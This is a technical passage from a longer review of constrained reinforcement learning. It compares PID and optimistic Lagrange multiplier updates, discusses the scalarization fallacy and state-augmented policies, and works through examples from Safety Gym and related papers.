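Δ = C − b

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

D ← max(0, C − C_prev)

λ ← max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

Here C_prev is the previous cost, and the gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the basic update with η = K_I.

The proportional term K_P Δ depends on the current violation and shrinks as soon as the cost falls. If the limit is 25 and the cost falls from 45 to 40, the integral term still grows by 15 K_I, but the proportional term falls by 5 K_P. If K_P is more than three times K_I, the multiplier falls even though the policy is still over the limit. Below the limit, the proportional term is negative and lowers the multiplier further.

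The integral term K_I I holds the multiplier at its final value, because the other two terms are zero once the cost equals the limit and stays there. A controller with only a proportional term needs a permanent violation to keep the multiplier positive. In the two-option problem, where the optimal multiplier is 1, this controller with K_P = 10 settles at p = 0.6, because it needs an excess of 0.1 to produce a multiplier of 1. The projection keeps I at or above zero, so a long safe period can't build up a negative total that would delay the response to the next violation.

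The derivative term K_D D raises the penalty when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit. The term is projected to be non-negative, so it does not oppose a falling cost.

A tight limit and an unsafe initial policy can make the integral grow very quickly. To prevent this, *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum with a weighted average, I ← I + w(Δ − I), where Δ is the violation. However, if Δ stays constant, the average settles at Δ, so it falls to zero when the violation does. The controller can therefore maintain a positive multiplier only while the cost exceeds the limit, just like a controller without an integral term.

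### Rescaling reward and cost

A multiplier that can jump also changes the size of the policy updates. At λ = 99, the cost gradient has 99 times its normal weight, and one update could ruin the policy. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the objective by 1 + λ:

(R(π) − λC(π)) / (1 + λ)

The best policy for a given λ stays the same, but the weights on reward and cost now add up to 1. At λ = 99 they are 0.01 and 0.99. The algorithm also learns separate value estimates for reward and cost, since a single estimate of r − λc would become outdated whenever λ changed.

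The right gains also depend on the units of reward. If all rewards are ten times larger, the optimal multiplier is ten times larger too, so the gains must increase by the same factor. Stooke and colleagues propose multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradient lengths, |∇R| / |∇C|, so that reward and cost have equal influence at λ = 1. They tested this by scaling the rewards of a navigation task by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three runs behaved very differently without the correction and were nearly identical with it.

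### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves to a series of goals among randomly placed hazards. Touching a hazard incurs a cost, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The main comparisons used four tasks:

| Task | Robot | Cost limit per episode |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | simple point robot | 25 |
| CarButton1 | car | 50 |
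| DoggoGoal2 | four legs, 12 joints | 50 |
| DoggoButton1 | four legs, 12 joints | 200 |

Stooke and colleagues trained a neural network policy with memory using proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in one update. They updated the multiplier about every 13,000 steps, or about 3,000 times in the longest runs of 40 million steps. Cost estimates were noisy because each update used so few episodes, so they smoothed the proportional and derivative terms and measured the change in cost over 15 updates instead of one.

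They scored safety by the strong violation, which ignores policies below the limit, and calculated it over the whole run with undiscounted episode costs.

Stooke and colleagues mostly compared the basic update with PI control, which omits the derivative term. They varied K_I over several orders of magnitude and set K_P to 0, 0.25 or 1. On all four tasks, a positive K_P lowered the total violation for every K_I below about 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the difference disappeared. On DoggoGoal2, PI control also reached combinations of high reward and low violation that the basic update did not reach at any K_I. The results are averages over four runs per setting, presented as curves instead of tables.

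Raising K_I alone also removed the cost oscillations, but it lowered the reward. On DoggoButton1, the basic update with K_I = 0.1 controlled the cost by swinging the multiplier between extremes, so some updates trained almost entirely on cost and others almost entirely on reward. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the multiplier stayed fairly steady, so the policy could improve its reward at every update.

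Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot on DoggoButton1. In another test, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit after 5 million steps, from 10 to 35 on PointGoal1 and from 50 to 100 on CarButton1. The derivative term made the cost approach the new limit more gradually, which would give a human supervisor more time to intervene.

The experiments are good evidence that a proportional term makes tuning easier on these tasks and reduces violations during training. They are weaker evidence about the deployed policy, because the safety score does not measure the last update separately.

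### The Sauté RL comparison

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) report a less favorable result in *Sauté RL*. Their own method aims to keep every episode's cost within the limit, not just the average, by letting the policy observe its remaining cost budget. As a baseline, they compared PID control (K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01) with a Lagrangian version of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO. PID control made training somewhat more stable, but they found no significant difference in performance even after considerable tuning. The ordinary Lagrangian method used its default settings on the Safety Gym tasks.

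In their Car Goal task, a car has to reach a goal next to a fixed unsafe region. The episode costs during training were:

| Method | Mean | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without a constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68.02 |
| TRPO with the basic multiplier | 16.65 | 51 | 64.07 |
| PID Lagrangian | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |

PID control had the lowest mean cost, but 1% of its episodes had a cost of 83 or more, compared with about 64 or more for the basic multiplier. Both Lagrangian methods had an average task score of 2.91. With the simpler point robot, the mean costs were 18.24 for PID control and 19.21 for the basic multiplier. The controller regulates only the average cost, so high quantiles alone don't mean that it failed.

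The choice of limit makes this a weak test of PID control. Sootla and colleagues set the limit at roughly the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, which was 20 for the point robot. A policy that ignores the constraint therefore comes close to satisfying it on average, so the optimal multiplier is near zero and a better update rule has little to improve. This limit suited their purpose, which was to show that the average cost can be acceptable even when some episodes have very high costs. Stooke and colleagues, by contrast, chose limits that unconstrained training clearly exceeded.

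### PI control beyond reinforcement learning

Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, study the same idea for neural networks in general. Their νPI update smooths the violation before using it in the proportional term. Let Δₜ be the violation at step t and ξₜ its moving average, ξₜ = νξₜ₋₁ + (1 − ν)Δₜ. Apart from the projection at zero, the update is

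λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + K_I Δₜ + K_P (ξₜ − ξₜ₋₁)

If ν = 0, so that there is no smoothing, and K_P = K_I, the update becomes an optimistic gradient step, λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + K_I(2Δₜ − Δₜ₋₁). The multiplier then rises faster than under the basic update when the violation grows, and more slowly when the violation shrinks by less than half in one step. It falls when the violation shrinks by more than half.

Sohrabi and colleagues also explain why momentum, which speeds up ordinary neural network training, can make a multiplier less stable. Momentum keeps a variable moving in its recent direction, and they prove that this is equivalent to νPI with a negative proportional gain. For the common momentum setting of 0.9, K_P is −9 times K_I. This negative gain does the opposite of damping, because the multiplier rises faster while the violation is shrinking and more slowly while it is growing.

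For quadratic problems with equality constraints, increasing K_P takes the continuous dynamics from oscillation to smooth convergence. This result is more precise than the 2020 analysis but still does not cover neural policies. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) extends guarantees for augmented Lagrangian methods to PI control, but only when training takes a single gradient step on the model between multiplier updates.

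Sohrabi and colleagues ran their experiments outside reinforcement learning. In one, an image classifier had to keep at most 30 percent of the connections in each layer active. The basic update overshot, leaving the layers 5 to 28 percentage points below the limit, and test accuracy was 84.1 percent. With νPI, all layers ended within 2 points of the limit and accuracy rose to 86.2 percent. When K_P was too large, the classifier ended over the limit.

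In a fairness task without smoothing, the proportional term amplified measurement noise and the multipliers became unstable. With smoothing at ν = 0.99, the multipliers settled faster than under the basic update, but the largest remaining violation was about 1.7 percent with either method. Noise is a greater concern in reinforcement learning because each cost estimate comes from a limited number of random episodes.

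### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared the basic update with PI control in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, without proposing a rival algorithm. They trained PPO with each update on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, using two cost limits per task and ten runs of 35 million steps per setting. Neither update was consistently better on reward and cost over the last 5 percent of training.

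The average cost met the limit in 12 of the 16 settings with the basic update and in 9 with PI control. The basic update never exceeded a limit by more than about 11 percent. PI control's worst result was on PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, where its cost was 27.5, against 9.1 for the basic update. PI control also earned more than three times the basic update's reward there, because the limit barely constrained its policy.

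The gains may explain much of this. Spoor and colleagues used K_P = K_I = 0.0001, without a derivative term, and acknowledge that they tried only this setting. With equal gains, the proportional term is only as large as the amount that the same violation adds to the integral term in one update, so the controller is almost purely integral. On DoggoButton1, Stooke and colleagues damped the oscillations with a K_P 100 times K_I. The integral gain is also very small. If the multiplier changes once per batch of 20,000 steps, a constant excess of 10 raises the integral term by only 1.75 over the whole run. The study shows that PI control can perform poorly with a common configuration, but it does not test the strong proportional control that worked in 2020.

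Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report a clearer advantage for PID control over the basic update. They tested each multiplier rule with four reinforcement learning algorithms on two navigation tasks. PID control had the lower violation rate during training in seven of the eight comparisons. With TRPO on the CarPush task, for example, it reduced the rate from 55 to 45 percent. But every PID version still had a rate of at least 44 percent, and results varied widely between runs.

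Zhang and colleagues' own controller, which estimates disturbances to the cost and tightens the limit gradually, had lower average rates in all eight comparisons, between 29 and 71 percent. Its stability analysis applies to a simplified model of how the multiplier affects cost, not to the training of a network. They also had less reason to find the best PID gains, because they developed the competing method.

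They also measured performance at the end of training on a task that limits a swimming robot's speed. PID control still had a violation rate of 28 percent with PPO and 38 percent with TRPO, while their controller had rates of 14 and 12 percent. The average costs under PID control were 22.4 with PPO and 21.3 with TRPO.

The main practical difficulty is still choosing good gains. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) warns that a large K_P makes the multiplier oscillate, while a large K_D makes it sensitive to noise. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) uses large gains early in training, to reduce violations quickly, and smaller ones near the limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes PID control as lacking theoretical guarantees and often performing no better in practice than the basic update.

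## Why the optimal multiplier may not yield the optimal policy, 2021

A better controller can bring the multiplier closer to its optimal value and keep it there, but even the exact optimal value may not be enough to find the optimal policy. In the two-option problem, every policy maximizes the Lagrangian at λ = 1. In 2021, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues showed that the same happens in a simple patrol task and proposed continuing to update the multiplier after training.

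### The monitoring problem

A robot moves between three regions, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂ at the next step. From R₁ or R₂ it can either stay or return to R₀. It has to spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and at least a third in R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. Reward and cost are averaged per step over an endless run, without discounting. Each step in R₀ earns a reward of 1. The first constraint uses a cost of 1 for each step outside R₁, the second uses a cost of 1 for each step outside R₂, and each average cost can be at most 2/3.

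The two requirements leave at most a third of the time for R₀, so a feasible policy earns a reward of at most 1/3. A policy that chooses each of its two available actions with probability 1/2 achieves this, because it spends a third of its time in each region. A deterministic policy without memory cannot meet both requirements, because it leaves R₀ in the same direction every time and so visits only one of R₁ and R₂ in the long run.

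Let v₀, v₁ and v₂ be the shares of time that the robot spends in the three regions. The Lagrangian is

L = v₀ + λ₁(v₁ − 1/3) + λ₂(v₂ − 1/3)

For fixed multipliers, the robot therefore earns 1 per step in R₀, λ₁ per step in R₁ and λ₂ per step in R₂, apart from a constant. The best behavior depends on which of these is largest:

| Multipliers | Best behavior | Shares of R₀, R₁, R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| both below 1, λ₁ larger | alternate between R₀ and R₁ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
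| both below 1, λ₂ larger | alternate between R₀ and R₂ | 1/2, 0, 1/2 |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | stay in R₁ | 0, 1, 0 |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | stay in R₂ | 0, 0, 1 |
| λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 | any | any |

The first four behaviors all neglect at least one region the robot has to monitor. If the multipliers are equal but not 1, the robot can divide its time between R₁ and R₂, but it spends either half its time in R₀ or none, instead of a third.

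When both multipliers equal λ, the dual function is 1/2 − λ/6 for λ below 1 and λ/3 for λ above 1. Its minimum, at λ = 1, is 1/3. This equals the best feasible reward, so there is no duality gap. But at these optimal multipliers, each step earns the same amount in every region. The Lagrangian is therefore 1/3 for all policies, and a learning algorithm that maximizes it could end up with any of them.

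### Optimal policies among the maximizers

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that every optimal policy of the constrained problem maximizes the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier λ*. With one constraint, this follows from two facts. An optimal policy meets the limit, so its Lagrangian at λ* is at least R*, and since the duality gap is zero, no policy has a Lagrangian above R* at λ*.

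The converse is false. Any policy π that maximizes the Lagrangian at λ* satisfies

R(π) = R* + λ*(C(π) − b)

If λ* is positive, a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at λ* can earn more than R* by exceeding the limit b, or less by staying below it. It is optimal only if its cost is exactly b. Finding such a maximizer is again a constrained problem. In the monitoring problem, every policy is a maximizer, so this is the same as the original problem.

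This difficulty is common because an MDP without constraints always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained one may require randomization. If every optimal policy of the constrained problem randomizes, the Lagrangian at λ* still has a deterministic maximizer, which is not optimal for the constrained problem. Csaba Szepesvári made this argument a year earlier in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* and also showed that the Lagrangian then has infinitely many maximizers. The Lagrangian is linear in the occupancy measure, so if two policies maximize it, so does every policy whose occupancy measure is a weighted average of theirs.

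Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move with probability 1/3, every strategy has expected winnings of zero. But only the uniform strategy leaves the opponent unable to gain by switching to another strategy. Similarly, the optimal policy and λ* are best responses to each other, but solving for the policy with λ* held fixed ensures only that the policy is a best response to λ*.

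He named the mistaken shortcut "the scalarization fallacy", since scalarization means combining several objectives into a single number. Ding and colleagues credit the name to him, and Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues use it as a heading in *ReLOAD* (2023). They also note, as an exception, that a fixed combination of rewards can come close to the right policy if the limit is close to the highest or lowest cost that any policy can have. In the two-option problem with a limit of 0, for example, any multiplier above 1 selects option B, which is optimal.

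The fallacy bears on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the broader claim that all goals can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints. Any fixed reward on the same states and actions has a deterministic optimal policy, so his argument holds however the combined reward weighs its parts. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) likewise conclude that no stationary reward function can express a larger class of problems that includes constrained MDPs. This objection does not apply to a reward that changes over time, such as the reward that a changing multiplier produces.

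Szepesvári acknowledges that randomization can be hard to justify to customers or regulators, because it makes decisions harder to reproduce and explain. But if only deterministic memoryless policies are allowed, even deciding whether any of them meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases.

### Updating the multiplier faster than the policy

Szepesvári suggested reversing the timescales used in Borkar's 2005 proof and most later proofs of its kind, so that the multiplier adapts faster than the policy, and simulated a problem equivalent to the two-option problem with a limit of 1/2. With step sizes of 1/√k for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier, the multiplier converged, but the policy kept swinging between its two extremes. With the step sizes swapped, the policy converged instead.

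A fast multiplier corrects the policy before it drifts far. If the policy picks option A slightly too often, the multiplier soon rises above 1 and the policy shifts towards B. If it picks A too rarely, the multiplier soon falls below 1.

He suggested this without proving it. He motivated it with Danskin's theorem, whose conditions this Lagrangian does not satisfy, and he knew of no complete analysis. He found the oscillations and slow convergence worrying even in this tiny, noiseless problem.

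### A policy with the multiplier as an input

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues do not look for a single optimal policy. They treat the multiplier as part of the state, so the policy receives both the robot's situation s and the current λ. Their method, state-augmented constrained reinforcement learning, has two phases:

1. In training, sample many states and multipliers, and use any reinforcement learning algorithm to find a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian for each λ. No multiplier updates take place in this phase.
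2. In deployment, run the trained policy for an epoch of T₀ steps with λ fixed. Then measure the average cost during the epoch, apply the basic update to λ, and repeat for as long as the robot operates.

The multiplier serves as a memory of past violations. In the monitoring problem, a large λ₁ means that the robot has neglected R₁, and it sends the robot there. This memory allows behavior that no deterministic memoryless policy can produce, such as repeating the cycle R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂, which spends a third of the time in each region.

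For η = 0.5, the updates are easy to follow by hand. A region's multiplier rises by 1/6 in an epoch without visits, falls by 1/12 if the robot alternates between the region and R₀, and falls by 1/3 if the robot stays there. Suppose that the policy is an exact best response, that it alternates when the larger multiplier is exactly 1, and that the extra step through R₀ between the two monitored regions is negligible. Starting from zero, the multipliers climb for 21 epochs and then repeat the following cycle:

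| Epoch | λ₁ | λ₂ | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.83 | 1.00 | alternate between R₀ and R₂ |
| 23 | 1.00 | 0.92 | alternate between R₀ and R₁ |
| 24 | 0.92 | 1.08 | stay in R₂ |
| 25 | 1.08 | 0.75 | stay in R₁ |
| 26 | 0.75 | 0.92 | alternate between R₀ and R₂ |
| 27 | 0.92 | 0.83 | alternate between R₀ and R₁ |

Over these six epochs, the robot spends exactly a third of its time in each region, which is optimal, although none of the six behaviors is optimal by itself.

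### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1 of the 2021 paper makes three assumptions. Some policy meets every constraint with a margin, costs differ from their limits by at most B at any step, and the average cost in an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run cost. If the policy is also an exact best response to each multiplier, then

- with probability 1, the average cost along the trajectory is at most b in the long run;
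- the expected average reward is at least R* − ηB²/2 in the long run.

The second bound is correct for one constraint. With m constraints, the proof replaces a sum of m squared violations with B², although each can be as large as B². The loss should therefore be ηmB²/2. In the monitoring problem, the two squared violations add up to at most 5/9, so for η = 0.5 the theorem guarantees a share of at least 0.19 for R₀. The idealized cycle achieves 0.33, so the bound can be quite loose.

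Both statements concern averages along one endless trajectory, not any single policy. In the abstract, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the stronger claim that the algorithm "provably samples actions from the optimal policy", and they kept this wording in the 2023 revision. In the cycle above, the robot stays in R₁ on half of its visits there, as it would under the optimal policy, but it does so by staying for the whole of some epochs and leaving immediately every time in others.

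The assumption of unbiased estimates is also hard to meet. Just after a policy switch, the robot is still where the previous policy left it, so its costs do not yet reflect the new policy. Another version of the theorem, in the appendix, allows for this bias if epochs are long enough and the dual function meets an extra growth condition.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues mention averaging all the policies as an alternative that works for some problems. Averaging the policies' action probabilities would fail here, as it did with the two corridors. A robot that followed the averages over the six-epoch cycle would spend only 27 percent of its time in R₁, too little to meet the requirement.

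### The simulations

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues first simulated the three-region problem for 1,000 epochs of 10 steps, with η = 0.5. In the last 20 epochs, the probability of staying in R₁ jumped between 0 and 1, for example at epoch 989, when λ₁ rose above 1. No epoch matched the required share of 1/3 for R₁, but the average over all epochs did.

They also ran an ordinary primal-dual method for 400,000 epochs of the same length. Its policy switched in the same way, but after a long delay. The multiplier λ₁ rose above 1 at around epoch 382,000, but the policy changed only at around epoch 390,000, because it had to relearn the best response each time. A policy that takes λ as an input already has this response and can switch at once, which keeps the temporary violations smaller. However, the size of the delay is weak evidence about a well-tuned primal-dual method, because the one they ran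 used a multiplier step size of only 0.0025, a 200th of the other method's.

In a larger test, the robot moved around a square of 10 by 10 units and had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of its time in four regions, respectively. Training took one million policy gradient iterations, using rollouts of 20 steps. In deployment, the multipliers changed after every step, with η = 0.01. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements and, on average, exceeded most of them by a wide margin.

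This is good evidence that the method can meet constraints with an approximate policy and with much shorter epochs than the theory suggests. The experiment does not test whether the reward is near-optimal, because the task had no reward apart from the constraints. The requirements also add up to only 50 percent of the robot's time, which leaves plenty of slack. *Multi-agent assignment via state augmented reinforcement learning* (Agorio, Van Alen and colleagues, 2024) later extended the method to teams of robots that divide tasks among themselves. It includes a feasibility guarantee and another monitoring experiment.

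### The costs of switching

A robot that uses this method never settles into one way of behaving, so before deployment an engineer has to test the policy's response to every multiplier it may encounter, together with the update rule. The robot must also measure its costs in the field, which is easy for time spent in a region but harder for a cost that only a simulator or a human rater can observe.

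The constraints can also fail within any short period. In the six-epoch cycle, the robot ignores R₁ in every other epoch. The violations in this cycle cancel out quickly because each multiplier stays between 0.75 and 1.08. A region's average share over n epochs can therefore fall short of the requirement by at most 2/(3n), or about 0.03 over 20 epochs. Violations that cancel out over time may be acceptable for surveillance, but not for avoiding collisions.

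The start of deployment is worse because the multipliers begin at zero, and the robot spends only about a quarter of its time in each monitored region until they approach 1. This takes 21 epochs with η = 0.5 and roughly 1,200 with η = 0.01, so a smaller step size improves the reward guarantee but prolongs the initial violation. Starting with multipliers from an earlier run would avoid most of this violation. The initial phase has no effect on an average over an endless run, but it can dominate a discounted total. With 10 steps per epoch and γ = 0.99, the first 21 epochs carry 88 percent of the total weight.

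### When the maximizer is unique

None of this is necessary if only one policy maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*. By Proposition 1, that policy is optimal, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the policies then approach it under the usual multiplier updates. In a finite problem, however, a unique maximizer is rare. Some maximizer is always deterministic, so a unique one must be deterministic. If λ* is positive, that policy's cost must also equal the limit b exactly, which is possible for only finitely many values of b because a finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies. If λ* is zero, the best unconstrained policy already meets the limit.

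Regularization makes the maximizer unique by changing the Lagrangian. In the two-option problem, adding τ times the entropy of the choice, a measure of its randomness, gives each multiplier a single best policy:

p = 1 / (1 + e^((λ − 1)/τ))

At λ = 1, the only maximizer is now p = 1/2, which the original Lagrangian could not single out. For constrained MDPs in general, Ding and colleagues add an entropy term for the policy and a quadratic term for the multiplier, and prove that the modified problem has exactly one saddle point.

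## Optimistic updates for the policy and the multiplier, 2023

Regularization changes the Lagrangian to give the policy a single target, whereas optimistic updates change only the steps that the policy and the multiplier take toward the Lagrangian's saddle point. Moskovitz and colleagues used this idea in ReLOAD (Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Ascent-Descent), and Ding and colleagues developed a related method at about the same time. Both groups proved that the final policy converges in finite problems with exact gradients, but only Moskovitz and colleagues also trained neural networks with optimistic updates.

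### A game with two numbers

In the standard test problem, one player chooses a number x to make the product xy small, and the other chooses y to make it large. The saddle point is x = y = 0.

The two-option problem is the same game in different variables. If x = p − 1/2 is the excess of the cost over the limit, and y = λ − 1 is the excess of the multiplier over its optimal value, the Lagrangian becomes

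L = 1/2 − xy

The policy maximizes L and so minimizes xy, while the multiplier does the opposite. Suppose both take plain gradient steps of size η at the same time:

x_{k+1} = x_k − ηy_k  and  y_{k+1} = y_k + ηx_k

Each step is at right angles to the line from the current point to the saddle point, so it increases the squared distance x² + y², by a factor of 1 + η². Moskovitz and colleagues take this calculation from Daskalakis and colleagues and use it to prove their Lemma 3.1, which states that the last iterate of mirror descent does not converge for some convex-concave games. Mirror descent is a family of methods that includes both plain gradient steps and the multiplicative policy update of the natural policy gradient method.

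The average of the iterates can still be close to the saddle point, because the points of the spiral lie on all sides of it. Whether the average converges depends on the step size, although Moskovitz and colleagues state that it converges in this example. With η = 0.1 and a starting distance of 1, the average is 0.12 from the saddle point after 200 steps and 1.44 after 1,000, because the spiral has grown so large. With η = 1/√1000, or about 0.03, the average is 0.02 away after 1,000 steps. As in the earlier theorems about averages, the step size has to be smaller for longer runs.

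An optimistic step uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one:

x_{k+1} = x_k − η(2y_k − y_{k−1})  and  y_{k+1} = y_k + η(2x_k − x_{k−1})

Since 2y_k − y_{k−1} = y_k + (y_k − y_{k−1}), this amounts to guessing the next gradient by assuming that it will change as much as it did last time. This turns the path inward, and in the long run the squared distance shrinks by a factor of (1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2 per step, or about 1 − η². With η = 0.1, the distance halves roughly every 140 steps, whereas plain steps double it in about the same time.

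In the two-option problem, consider a run with η = 0.1 that starts at p = 1/2 and λ = 0.8. After 1,000 optimistic steps, p is within about 0.001 of 1/2. With plain steps, p swings to 0 or 1 after roughly 200.

The idea is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. Korpelevich's extragradient method of 1976 takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient for the real step from the original point. This requires two gradients per update. Popov's 1980 variant needs only one because it reuses the gradient from the previous trial step. In 2018, Daskalakis and colleagues applied optimistic steps to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data and another is trained to distinguish it from real data. This training is also a two-player game and can oscillate for the same reason.

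### When only the multiplier is optimistic

Lemma 3.2 of Moskovitz and colleagues shows that making only the multiplier optimistic does not work in general, although it would let any existing reinforcement learning algorithm train the policy unchanged. In the game xy, one optimistic player and one plain player do not reach the saddle point. The main text describes the players as cycling, while the appendix proves that their path is unstable, so the distance to the saddle point grows. Both descriptions are reasonable because the squared distance grows by a factor of only about 1 + η⁴ per step. With a step size of η = 0.1, the distance takes almost 14,000 steps to double.

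The lemma seems to conflict with the success of PID control, which also changes only the multiplier. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that it may explain why PID control has no guarantee for the last iterate. But an optimistic multiplier step is only the special case of PI control with equal gains, as in the νPI update of Sohrabi and colleagues without smoothing. Other PI controllers have different gains. Let the proportional gain be κ times the integral gain, and let the x player take plain steps:

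x_{k+1} = x_k − ηy_k

y_{k+1} = y_k + ηx_k + κη(x_k − x_{k−1})

To see whether the path spirals inward or outward, look for solutions in which every step multiplies both variables by the same complex number μ. Its angle describes the rotation, and its size |μ| describes the growth. Substituting into the two equations and eliminating x and y gives

(μ − 1)² = −η²(1 + κ(μ − 1)/μ)

For small η, μ is close to 1 + iη. Putting this into the right side gives the next approximation, μ ≈ 1 + iη − κη²/2. The squared growth factor is therefore

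|μ|² ≈ (1 − κη²/2)² + η² ≈ 1 + (1 − κ)η²

The basic update has κ = 0 and spirals outward. An optimistic multiplier has κ = 1, which cancels the growth to this order and leaves only the tiny factor that underlies Lemma 3.2. A PI controller with κ above 1 spirals inward. In continuous time, any positive proportional gain damps the oscillation. With finite simultaneous steps, the proportional term must also overcome the growth that the steps add.

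The gain can also be too large. Without the approximation, the condition for convergence is κ − 1 > κ²η². With η = 0.1, κ must lie between about 1.01 and 99. If the two players use different step sizes, η² stands for their product.

This fits the conflicting PID results. Stooke and colleagues damped oscillations with κ = 100, while Spoor and colleagues used equal gains, which correspond to κ = 1. But the calculation is for a plain player in the game xy, not a neural policy in a robot simulation, so it does not prove that the gains caused the difference.

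The order of the updates matters as well. Sohrabi and colleagues recommend updating the multiplier first and then using its new value to train the model. In the game xy, this means replacing y_k with y_{k+1} in the step for x. The squared growth factor then becomes exactly 1 − κη² for small steps. With η = 0.1, the factors per step are:

| κ | Both updated at the same time | Multiplier first, then policy |
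|---|---|---|
| 0 (basic update) | 1.0100 | 1.0000 |
| 1 (optimistic multiplier) | 1.0001 | 0.9900 |
| 2 | 0.9900 | 0.9800 |
| 10 | 0.9002 | 0.9000 |

A single optimistic player is therefore enough in this game when the updates alternate. Lemma 3.2 is correct for simultaneous updates, which is how Moskovitz and colleagues define the procedure, but many training programs update the multiplier before the policy. Optimism in the multiplier alone may thus be more useful in practice than the lemma suggests, although this calculation covers only one small game and doesn't prove the result for constrained MDPs.

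*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* also studies optimism in the multiplier alone, with adjustable strength. Its guarantees cover the single-step setting, where more optimism allows training to reach more of the possible solutions but makes the problem numerically harder.

### ReLOAD in occupancy space

In a finite constrained MDP, the Lagrangian is linear in the occupancy measure and linear in the multiplier, so it has the same structure as xy. Moskovitz and colleagues apply optimistic steps to both. In each update, the occupancy measure moves toward higher values of the reward

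2(r − λ_k c) − (r − λ_{k−1} c)

while staying within the set of valid occupancy measures. The multiplier follows

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η(2C_k − C_{k−1} − b))

where C_k is the cost at step k. Their Theorem 3.6 proves convergence for a general class of problems that includes this one. It allows each player to use its own measure of distance, which is convenient because action probabilities suit multiplicative updates and multipliers suit ordinary gradient steps. The step size must stay below 1/(2L), where L bounds how quickly the gradients change as the two players move.

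In Corollary 4.1, Moskovitz and colleagues apply the theorem to constrained MDPs and conclude that the last iterate converges for any η between 0 and 1/2. They assume L = 1 because the problem is bilinear, but a bilinear problem can have any L. With ordinary gradient steps, a safe value of L is the length of the cost vector, the square root of the sum of c(s, a)² over all state-action pairs. If 100 pairs have a cost of 1 and the rest have none, this length is 10 and the theorem guarantees convergence only for η below 0.05. ReLOAD's last iterate still converges if η is small enough.

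ReLOAD's convergence is consistent with the scalarization fallacy. In the two-option problem, every p maximizes the Lagrangian at λ = 1, but under ReLOAD any p other than 1/2 would keep changing the multiplier, so the policy and multiplier can stop changing only at the saddle point.

Corollary 4.1 gives no convergence rate. Theorem 3.7 proves that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, but it requires curvature that the Lagrangian of a constrained MDP lacks. Ding and colleagues point out that existing results for bilinear games can supply such a rate in occupancy space. They also describe a version that avoids the projection onto valid occupancy measures.

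That projection is a practical obstacle, since it requires the transition probabilities. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore also give a version that updates the policy directly:

π_{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) · exp( η(2Q_k(s, a) − Q_{k−1}(s, a)) )

Here Q_k(s, a) is the expected total of r − λ_k c after action a in state s, if the system then follows π_k. Reward and cost are not linear in the policy, so Corollary 4.1 does not cover this update. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis lacks theory for the nonconvex case.

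### Changes for neural networks

With a tabular policy, an algorithm can store the previous gradient and subtract it. With a neural network, the algorithm estimates each gradient from a sample of recent experience, so the previous gradient comes from different states and actions. The difference between the two gradients then reflects the change of sample as well as the change of policy. ReLOAD therefore keeps a copy of the previous value network and evaluates it and the current one on the same sample. It does the same for the cost estimates in the multiplier update. It also limits how far each update can move the policy, as TRPO and PPO do.

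Moskovitz and colleagues tested these changes on a two-state problem where reward and cost are the same quantity, which is constrained to at most half of its maximum. A small network trained with ReLOAD came close to the saddle point, apart from some noise. The version without optimism circled around the saddle point, and averaging its network weights did not help. ReLOAD without the limit on policy changes also failed to converge. Reusing the previous gradient worked almost as well as full ReLOAD, probably because successive samples are so similar when there are only two states. Errors in the value estimates made the final result much worse.

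In a second test, called Catch, an agent moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. Each step in the three leftmost columns adds 0.2 to a total limited to 1.0, so the agent can stay there for about five steps. Without optimistic updates, the agent alternated between lingering on the left and ignoring balls that fell there. With ReLOAD, it waited on the right until the last moment, then moved left to catch the ball.

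### The walker that lies down

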